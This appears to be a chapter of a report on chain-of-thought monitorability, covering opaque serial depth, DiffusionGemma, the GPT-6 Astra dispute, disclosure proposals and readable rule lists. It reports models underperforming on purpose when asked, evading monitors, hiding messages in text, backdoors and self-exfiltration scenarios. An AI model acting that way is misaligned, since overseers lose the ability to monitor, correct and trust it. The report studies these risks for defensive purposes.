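| Architecture | Where unread results can go | Growth of opaque serial depth | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | Up through the layers | O(L(log T + log D)) | 26 × (15 + 11) = 676 |
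| Recurrent network | Up, and on to the next token | O((L + T) log D) | (26 + 32,768) × 11 = 360,734 |
| Transformer with 1,000 latent thoughts | Up, and back to the first layer 1,000 times | O(L × 1,000 × (log T + log D)) | 676,000 |
| Any of these with an unreadable memory | Into later sessions | No bound from L, T and D | None |

A recurrent network isn't always as deep as the way engineers run it suggests. Some designs, including one called Mamba, update their state with a rule of the form

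s<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>t</sub>s<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub>,

in which a<sub>t</sub> and x<sub>t</sub> depend on the current token but not on the state. Two updates in a row then give

s<sub>2</sub> = a<sub>2</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>s<sub>0</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>) + x<sub>2</sub> = (a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>1</sub>)s<sub>0</sub> + (a<sub>2</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>),

which is a single update of the same form. A computer can therefore merge the updates in pairs, as in the sum of 1,000 numbers, and get through 1,024 of them in about ten rounds. Circuit depth belongs to the function, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a transformer, even though engineers usually run it one token at a time. If the rule replaced negative states with zero before each new update, this shortcut would no longer work.

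Looped transformers are another intermediate case. They run the same layers several times before choosing each token, so running the whole network k times multiplies the depth by k. Looping alone need not be alarming, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. But in one variant, the first loop over a new token can read what the last loop stored for earlier tokens. Depth then grows with every token, and the model could keep reasoning in its stored activations while the visible text is filler.

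### Fixed rules for what counts as readable

All these results depend on which points the analyst marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst and suggest two ways to make it. One is to test whether people who see only the text at a given point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to consider what training rewarded. The words probably mean what people take them to mean if training rewarded the model for imitating human writing, but this is less certain if it also rewarded solving problems.

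In the second case, researchers can replace each thought with a paraphrase and see whether the model still performs as well. A drop in performance suggests that the model was relying on something in the wording that people don't see. But performance can also drop because the model isn't used to the paraphrased style, so one researcher first fine-tuned the model lightly on both original and paraphrased text.

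These checks are sensible, but nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, working at Redwood Research, replace them with fixed rules. They call the result NLS depth because it measures the distance between points rooted in natural language. To count as readable, a point must meet these requirements.

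- The model first learned to produce its output there by imitating material that people understand. Code, images and audio count, and so does text written by other models.
- The output consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that stage of training. This excludes raw activations, invented tokens with no human meaning, and blends of several tokens.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data.
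- Training never sends gradients back through the tokens as if they were adjustable numbers. Sheffield and colleagues think the other rules already imply this, but they state it separately because such training could easily fill a representation with content that means nothing to people.

The rule about types of data closes a loophole. A company could build a model that reasons in activations, then add one network that translates those activations into long passages of text and another that translates the text back. Every step would then pass through something that looked like language. But if the translation was accurate enough, the text would just be a code for the activations, and the company could remove both translators without changing how the model worked. Sheffield and colleagues count that text as unreadable.

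By contrast, the rules are very permissive about ordinary training. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the gibberish still counts as readable. This lets a company settle the figure in advance, because the first training stage, the layout and the planned product are all known before training begins, whereas nobody can predict how garbled the text will become. If the rules required clean English, companies would also be tempted to train the chain of thought to look clean, and the model might then learn to write clean text that had little to do with its reasoning.

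The rules apply to whole systems as well as single networks. A group of agents that send each other text has the same NLS depth as its deepest member. If the agents exchange activations, the longest chain of exchanges counts toward the depth.

### The same model with a different number

Sheffield and colleagues also change the gates. Each of their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10<sup>26</sup> gates. Multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero takes three steps under the Google DeepMind rules but one under theirs. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit number, which saves another step in many sums.

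These and similar savings give a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, made up of 73 for each of 22 layers, 79 for each of the other four, and 32 for choosing the token. Google DeepMind's figure for the same model was 4,490. The tiny network with a depth of 9 would need only one gate, because it turns one number into one number.

A depth figure therefore can't be interpreted without the rules used to calculate it. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated under the same rules. "Three times as deep as Gemma 3 1B" would mean roughly the same under either set of rules, and would reveal little about the model's design.

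For a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they give an approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log<sub>2</sub> d + log<sub>2</sub> S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed result.

They applied the measure to a range of models with published weights. None of the models that write their reasoning as text had an NLS depth above 17,000, and depth mostly followed the number of layers. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses for each token, so a model has to use about 16 times as many weights to be twice as deep. If developers keep increasing training computation fivefold each year and divide it between model size and data as they have in the past, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Replacing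 the written chain of thought with 1,000 latent steps would immediately multiply depth by 1,000.

This difference in scale is the best argument for the measure, because a measurement that is off by a factor of two would still separate today's models from one that does all its reasoning in activations.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, measured much deeper than similar models. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a rescaling procedure of about 100 steps, which adds about 12,200 steps (100 × 2 × 61) to the path. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't contain any reasoning worth worrying about. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might give less weight to long runs of operations that take very little compute. They also report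 that the deepest remaining path is 25% shorter without these procedures, so the flaw seems to explain only part of the model's high figure.

Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is also unusually deep for its size. It uses a recurrent mechanism whose updates a computer can merge, though less efficiently than Mamba's. Sheffield and colleagues consider this extra depth a real but moderate concern.

The two groups agree about ordinary chains of thought and disagree mainly about designs between text and activations.

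| What passes from one step to the next | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought after reinforcement learning | Probably readable today, but perhaps not after much more of this training | Readable, even if garbled |
| Blends of several possible tokens | Readable | Not readable |
| Complete drafts of a text, as tokens only | Readable | Readable |
| Activations | Depends on training; probably not readable if it rewarded only solving problems | Not readable |

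### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how much can depend on these judgements. This text diffusion model starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises them all at once, rather than writing from left to right. After up to 48 revisions, the tokens form a finished passage. For a longer answer, the model adds that passage to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

The model passes its current draft from one revision to the next, along with a list of numbers for each position. People can read the draft but not these lists, each of which blends the candidate tokens for its position. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, the blend is 0.7 times the list of numbers for "cat" plus 0.3 times the list for "dog".

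In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (June 2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculated DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth twice and compared the results with the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma is based on. All three figures are for a text of about 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the drafts and blends are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
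| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure applies only if the model makes all 48 revisions. It normally stops after 12 to 16, so the depth in ordinary use would be about a third of that figure.

To find out which figure was more appropriate, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information in the blends. In one version, they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and in another, only those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, so it evidently didn't need the rest of the blend for these tasks.

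Engels and colleagues then examined the remaining tokens, using 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations. With the 3% rule, even after the first revision, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled a token in the final text at the same position or within ten positions of it, so they were mostly early guesses at that text. With the eight-token rule, once the model was nearly certain of one token, the other seven were mostly unrelated to the final text. These seven may well be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

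Some of the model's reasoning appears only in the drafts. In one experiment, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 in a draft, used it to work out the later terms and only then replaced it, so the 3 did not appear in the answer.

The final text can also give a false impression of the order in which the model worked. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. After four revisions, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three, it filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. An ordinary model can't do this because it can't change a token it has already written.

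Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a deep model, because blends of tokens break their rule about outputs. They doubt that techniques for interpreting activations can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect these techniques to work less well as models grow.

For the model Google released, the experiments are better evidence than the rule because they tested what the blends contain. But they measured average performance, and the backdoored coding assistant described earlier would score normally on benchmarks if it used an unreadable channel only when its trigger appeared. Engels and colleagues say that finding the tasks on which their restriction fails is an open problem. They also warn that the result may depend on how this model was designed and trained, and that a lot of reinforcement learning could make the blends less readable. A company deciding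 whether to train a larger diffusion model would therefore have to rely mostly on the rule.

Reading the drafts also takes more work than reading a chain of thought. With 16 revisions and eight tokens at each of 256 positions, a monitor would have to read 32,768 tokens for every 256 the user sees.

### How much a low bound guarantees

An upper bound can be far above the real figure, especially when a program calculates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that calculates the bound in a few seconds instead of several hours, but its result for Gemma 3 1B is 5,728, 28% more than their calculation by hand. The program misses shortcuts that a person would notice, such as including a final addition in a sum the network is already doing.

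Comparisons between designs are therefore less reliable than the exact numbers make them look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. The program gave a bound of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token, and they concluded that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth. But their model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they ran the program on 512 tokens of text for their model and 128,000 for Gemma. The figures that Engels and colleagues later obtained with the same program show the opposite pattern. The bound was 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which isn't one. Either the design doesn't reduce depth in general, or the program overcounts some of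 its operations.

Even an exact figure would show only how many steps are available. A better-trained network can do more in the same number of steps, just as an experienced chess player sees more in ten seconds than a beginner. A company's models could therefore leave more and more reasoning unwritten even if their depth stayed constant. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues measure what models can do without a chain of thought, and project that this could reach 25 minutes' worth of reasoning by 2030 if trends continue.

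A low depth also doesn't mean that the written reasoning is honest or that anybody reads it. In theory, a transformer can hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no reader could detect them. A model could learn to do this from the output of a much deeper model, and Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose when they train models this way. The message board in the Hugging Face incident consisted of readable text, so it would have added nothing to the system's NLS depth. A hidden store of activations would have added a great deal, but only if the analyst had known to include it, because the calculation covers only the parts the analyst lists.

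An inspector also can't tell from the number what the unread steps are for. The two coding assistants have the same layout, so they have the same depth. A low depth wouldn't prevent the backdoor from working, because recognising three particular tokens and inserting a prepared security hole takes very few steps.

A low bound is more useful against harms that need long planning. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model that tries to set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company that built it. The model would have to make a plan, anticipate problems and revise the plan, with many steps that depend on earlier ones. If it can do only a few thousand elementary operations between tokens, much of that work probably has to appear in the text, where a monitor might catch it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore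 asks companies to publish depth figures that outsiders have verified, alongside tests of how well monitors can follow the written reasoning. No leading company has published such a figure for a model with a secret architecture, although OpenAI has made a rough claim about the depth of GPT-6 Astra.

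## Judging an undisclosed architecture from outside: the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, a news report claimed that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, as a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before choosing each token. OpenAI responded with one sentence about the model's depth, but it has not published the layout or a calculated figure for the depth. Outsiders have had to use that sentence, the model's behaviour and OpenAI's own safety tests to judge how much Astra can reason without writing its reasoning down.

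### What was reported and what OpenAI confirmed

The story came from an article in The Information, a technology publication. The publication's broadcast about it, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, refers to a "new looping reasoning architecture". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the following day, says that the article compared the design to one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, and reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

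Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied a few hours later that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that monitoring chains of thought was fragile and getting harder, for reasons that didn't depend on architectural changes.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has confirmed that Astra uses looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping, which would amount to a confirmation. But Pachocki did not mention looping in his sentence about depth, and two months later Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, still wrote that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed it.

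| Question | State of the public evidence |
|---|---|
| Does Astra reuse layers? | The Information reported it; OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it |
| How many times? | Undisclosed; the forum post guesses three or four |
| How deep is it? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, according to Pachocki, who gave no figure or method |
| Does that depth cover one token or a whole answer? | Undisclosed |
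| Could OpenAI raise the number of loops later? | Undisclosed |

Pachocki's claim allows a wide range, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth either. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could be as deep as an ordinary network of 50 to 200 layers. Both a 200-layer network and a 50-layer network that runs four times would fit the claim. Even 200 layers would only double GPT-4's depth, whereas 1,000 latent thoughts would increase a network's depth a thousandfold.

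The fourth question in the table matters more, because some looped designs get deeper with every token. Suppose a network runs 10 loops but can store only five sets of results, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. The next token's first loop then reads what the previous token's sixth loop stored. Each token extends the chain of unread steps by about five loops, so after 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 5,000 loops long. Counting only one token's steps would still give a low figure. Nothing suggests that Astra works this way. A definition of depth like Google DeepMind's would count the whole chain, but Pachocki didn't say which definition he was using.

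### Did Astra cross a line?

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together the attack on Hugging Face.

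The line Adler had in mind was informal. Concern about losing readable reasoning extends across the industry, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the paper didn't commit those companies to anything, and in the summer of 2026 safety researchers were still arguing about what a commitment should contain.

If Pachocki's figure is right and covers everything between readable tokens, it is hard to call Astra itself a departure. Several experts Kahn interviewed were more worried about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

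Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a more specific problem, that the number of loops might be a "dial". Getting a deeper ordinary network means training one, which is slow and expensive, but a developer might train a looped network with few loops and add more afterwards with little or no extra training. Greenblatt therefore wanted to know whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth, whether its ability to reason without writing had jumped above the trend, and whether the design made it natural to add far more loops in the next training run.

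Published research gives some reason to doubt that the number of loops will grow. Geiping and colleagues' model, with 3.5 billion weights, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. But Ouro, a later looped model, used four, and Loopie, a larger one with 20 billion weights, used two. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes this as a sign that small numbers of loops are currently more efficient. However, its author got its survey of the research from an AI model and had not read most of the papers, and none of them covers a network anywhere near Astra's probable size.

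A factor of two may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked specialists in circuit complexity about arguments of this type, and reports that so far they think a bound on depth helps much only if it is very low. In the forum post's experiments on models with published weights, 1.3 times as many layers went with roughly twice the time horizon without a chain of thought. (The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model gets right half the time.) At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, since 1.3<sup>2.6</sup> ≈ 2 and 2<sup>2.6</sup> ≈ 6. The post's author warns that the experiments had several confounders, and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Evading a monitor seems to depend less on depth. Joey Yudelson estimated that a model would need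 six to eight times as many layers to be twice as good at it in one set of sabotage tests.

### Arithmetic without written steps

A tester who posted results on the forum LessWrong tried to probe Astra's depth from outside. The test gives a model a long list of small calculations, each of which may depend on earlier ones, and asks for one final value. A list might begin with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and continue like this:

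- b = b − d, so b is now 6
- d = a + 1, so d is now 9
- b = b − c, so b is now 4
- c = d − b, so c is now 5

The prompt contains the calculations but not their results, and the model has to reply with a single number. Customers can switch off reasoning in most of OpenAI's other models but not in Astra, so the tester instructed Astra not to reason and checked that OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens was zero each time.

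The tester measured how long the list could get before a model was right only half the time. Astra's limit was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The tester found this surprising given Pachocki's statement, but accepted that it proved nothing by itself.

Astra then turned out to be able to predict the answers to some long but simple lists without doing all the steps. Multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others, so the tester wrote two new versions without them. One used only swaps of values between variables, and the other used addition, subtraction and an operation on binary digits. Every model did worse on these, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

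### Why the result can't settle the depth

A network must do a chain of dependent calculations in order, because each step uses the result of the one before. The longest chain it can finish before answering depends on how many layers it has and how many it needs for each step, so chain length doesn't measure depth directly. If GPT-4 had 100 layers and needed ten for each step, it could do ten steps. A network with 200 layers that needed three for each step could do 66, more than six times as many, and its depth would still be within Pachocki's factor of two.

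A network can also merge steps in pairs, as with Mamba's updates. Any series of swaps is equivalent to a single rearrangement, so a network could combine 1,024 swaps in ten rounds of pairing. The version with binary operations has no such obvious shortcut, so it is the better test of depth, and the tester thought so too.

| Possible explanation for Astra's lead | Does it conflict with Pachocki's claim? | Evidence that would test it |
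|---|---|---|
| Many more layers or loops for each token | Yes | The computation graph |
| Late loops feed early loops for later tokens | Only if his figure covers the whole answer | The graph, including what the network stores between tokens |
| Up to twice the depth, with fewer layers needed for each step | No | The graph, and experiments on the network's activations |
| Shortcuts or good guesses | No | New tasks designed to block them |
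| Unwritten reasoning that OpenAI's token count missed | No | OpenAI's server records |

Outsiders can pursue only the fourth of these without the company's help. Better tasks have already reduced Astra's lead from four to three, but no list of tasks can exclude every shortcut. An inspector who had the graph could check the first two by calculation.

Other tests confirm that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. The AISI measured its horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. This large jump partly answers Greenblatt's second question, though its cause is as uncertain as the cause of Astra's lead in arithmetic.

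*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how rough such figures can be. The researchers tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them. A standard curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 150 minutes, but there were too few long tasks for the curve to mean much. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead removed the sets on which Astra's results hardly varied, they got 9.2 minutes. They guess that the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes but think it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. GPT-5.5 had scored 3.0 minutes, and they had previously predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

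They also found that appending irrelevant text, the numbers from 1 to 500, to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. This improvement is compatible with either an ordinary transformer or a network whose late loops feed later tokens. Extra tokens give both designs more room for unwritten reasoning in parallel, but they add depth only in the second.

### Measuring monitorability directly

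For most safety purposes, depth matters because it affects monitorability, which developers can test without settling the dispute over the architecture. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, a second model, the monitor, reads a record of what Astra did, answers a question about it, and is scored on whether the answer is correct. The monitor gets only the chain of thought in some runs, only the actions and outputs in others, and the full record in the rest.

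The questions come from three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, the experimenters change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced Astra's answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took.
- In an outcome test, the experimenters can establish some fact about the result, for instance that a program cheats, and the monitor has to detect it.

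The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. This is the square of the two shares' geometric mean, which is the measure OpenAI uses. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

Astra's chains of thought scored lower than those of GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, and OpenAI calls the decrease substantial. Most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter chains that left out or played down information the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but it persisted in two test environments. Comparing chains of equal length helps identify the cause, but it understates the practical change, because monitors read the chains Astra actually writes, which are much shorter than its predecessor's at the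 same medium setting.

Astra can also shape its chain of thought on request far better than earlier models. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about style or content only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, while Astra reached 60.9%. When told to underperform without being noticed, it usually succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide a long piece of necessary reasoning in unrelated text, so tasks that require written reasoning should still leave a trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers asked for it, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

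Astra's score fell when the testers asked it to be less monitorable, so a deceptive model could in principle distort these scores. The AISI independently examined some of the relevant abilities, but it had no time to test Astra's monitorability on long tasks with tools and made no claim about its monitorability overall.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't particularly explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The company hasn't published an experiment that would let others check this, such as a comparison of two models that differ only in the architecture change. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, more challenging to monitor than past models, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. This gives OpenAI's claim some indirect support, because a decline in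 monitorability at three companies suggests a shared cause, such as growing capability or similar training. But none of the three publishes its architecture, so the shared cause could be architectural too.

### Redwood's proposal for verified reports

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that companies replace statements like Pachocki's with figures that others could rely on. A company would report its models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, as Sheffield and colleagues also recommend, and have outsiders verify the figure. It would also publish its method so that anyone could apply it to the public model.

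The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. A company that had scaled up a much deeper version of Astra internally would therefore have to report it, which partly addresses the concern behind Greenblatt's dial. Ideally, companies would also disclose whether their agents exchange activations or store shared memories as activations. Redwood wants this stated separately because some ways of sharing activations between agents could allow a lot of unreadable communication while adding little depth.

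The outsiders might not need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, along with a way for staff to report false statements to the verifier. Secretive companies could accept this more easily, but it is weaker than running a program on the real graph. Engineers may honestly disagree about what counts as readable, and an interviewer who has never seen the layout may not know to ask about the results that loops store between tokens.

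Companies could also, or instead, report how much a new design improves unwritten reasoning compared with overall ability. Suppose that in past models, a 10-point gain on a general index came with a 5-point gain on the same tasks without a chain of thought. On that trend, a new design that gains 4 points overall should gain 2 without a chain of thought. If it gained 12 without one, that would be a clear warning, whatever the graph looked like.

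Redwood also wants third parties to review the evidence on monitorability about every six months, with unredacted results and the freedom to run their own experiments. Testers would first simply ask the model to evade a monitor, then improve the prompts, and then fine-tune the model, because it might deliberately do badly when only asked. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and what evidence would persuade it that one of them is safe.

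### Five indicators for regular disclosure

Davies and Bearman propose that companies report a small set of indicators with each model. They scored 21 candidates for qualities such as informativeness and feasibility, then chose one for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and hard tasks require it | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw chain of thought and to relevant details of the architecture |
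| People can read it | A legibility score on a standard scale |
| It reflects the real computation | Scores on a range of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system |
| It adds something to watching actions alone | The difference in performance between monitors with and without the chain of thought |

The architecture is a recent addition. The July version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, written for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, asked for outside access to the chain of thought alongside four indicators. The Astra case shows why that wasn't enough, since outsiders could read everything a model writes and still not know whether it had needed to write it.

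The last indicator measures how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. If it catches 90% of bad behaviour with the chain and 60% without it, the chain adds 30 percentage points. On OpenAI's averages, this gain was smaller for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the monitor that saw everything did worse and the monitor that saw only actions did better. Part of the second monitor's improvement was spurious, since in one environment its score rose because Astra was clumsier at hiding what it had done.

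Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October. None of the companies had reported all five indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them, which suggests that the full set is feasible. The proposal doesn't prescribe particular tests, so that companies can adopt better ones and have less opportunity to train for a fixed target. As a result, two companies' legibility scores may not be comparable. Davies and Bearman therefore want embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation to repeat their audit with deeper access.

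They hope that disclosure will deter companies from letting monitorability decline, but concede that Astra is evidence against relying on this. OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability had declined, drew a good deal of criticism and released the model anyway.

### Committing to an architecture or to a result

If disclosure isn't enough, companies could agree on a limit. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, researchers had already debated what to limit. "Neuralese" there means reasoning in activations instead of words.

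The opening post argues that companies should use a model internally only if it still fails, after serious attempts to bring out its abilities, to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, including analysis of activations. On this view, unreadable reasoning is dangerous almost entirely because it helps a model hide sabotage, so the rule should directly measure whether the model can do so. A company could therefore pass with a strange architecture if it had excellent tools for reading activations, but would fail with an ordinary transformer that had become too good at concealment.

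One reply is that such a rule would be hard to enforce once a model exists. By then people have worked on it for months and have strong incentives to ship it, so every doubtful result leads to a dispute about whether the test was fair. Retraining with a different architecture is extremely expensive, so the company would probably do a little fine-tuning instead and declare the problem fixed. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for, whereas a readable chain of thought can reveal others.

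The opening post answers that it is easier to get a new technique dropped with clear evidence of harm than with only a theory. This is probably true of any particular dispute inside a company, but the argument depends on the evidence arriving in time.

Another objection is that horizon estimates may reveal a new architecture too late, because it might make little difference at first and then improve faster. Suppose an ordinary design and a new one both start with a horizon of 4 minutes without written reasoning, and each generation multiplies the ordinary design's horizon by 1.5 and the new one's by 2. After one generation, the horizons are 6 and 8 minutes, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates for Astra. After four, they are about 20 and 64 minutes, but by then the company may have built everything else around the new design.

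Another participant favours a ban on architectures whose depth can grow without limit, because mathematics can define these precisely, while "unmonitorable" remains vague.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra would probably have satisfied a rule about architecture, since any sensible limit would allow twice the depth of GPT-4. It is much less clear whether Astra would have satisfied a rule about results. In one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that read Astra's reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt. But OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give sabotage attempts its highest priority, and monitors looking for deliberate underperformance often missed it. Whoever chose the test and the monitor would therefore have decided the outcome, a problem critics of such rules had predicted.

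OpenAI has made a partial commitment on results. It says in Astra's system card that it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models remain aligned, but it has not published the limit.

The case for making both commitments is stronger than for making either alone. A limit on depth can stop a thousandfold increase before anyone pays for the training run, and an outsider with access to the graph can check that the model stays within the limit. But the limit would not have prevented Astra's decline if OpenAI is right that something other than depth caused it. A measured minimum could catch a decline from any cause if the company agrees on the tests before training and lets someone else run them.

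## Models built to be readable

An inspector with full access to an ordinary network still has to make sense of billions of unlabelled weights. Some researchers therefore think developers should build models that people can read from the start, rather than explain them afterwards. This works well for some decisions about people, but for language models it has so far been either very expensive or hard to verify.

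### The case against explaining afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models in settings such as bail and medicine. Developers there often train a simpler model to imitate a black box, then present the imitation as an explanation. Rudin objects that the explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then compute the same thing as the original and nobody would need the original. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and a user can't tell which ones.

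An imitation can also match every prediction while using different information. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

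Many people accept these problems because they assume that a readable model would be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data (tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests). When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because they could find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

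### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS derived from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, and uses the first rule that applies:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
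3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences gets a prediction of arrest, and a 40-year-old with the same record does not.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, split the records into ten parts and tested each part with rules learned from the other nine. On average, the rules were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The standard deviation across parts was almost two percentage points, so this is effectively a tie.

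CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects the prediction for at least one person in 100. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the program calculates the best score that any completed version of each unfinished list could reach. If it has already found a list that scores better, it discards the unfinished list and every list that begins the same way. When no unfinished lists remain, the program has proved that no list built from the same candidate rules scores better on the training data than the best one it found. On the data sets that Angelino and colleagues tried, this generally took about ten minutes.

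Short rules also reduce the risk of data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup> ≈ 0.73), compared with about 3% for the three entries that the rules need. A judge can see immediately that the rules leave out how serious the current crime is. COMPAS leaves it out as well, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

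Readable rules can still be unfair. Both CORELS and COMPAS flagged Black people more often than others, among those who were later arrested and among those who were not. With CORELS, anyone can read the rules to see why, and argue about whether age and past arrests are acceptable grounds.

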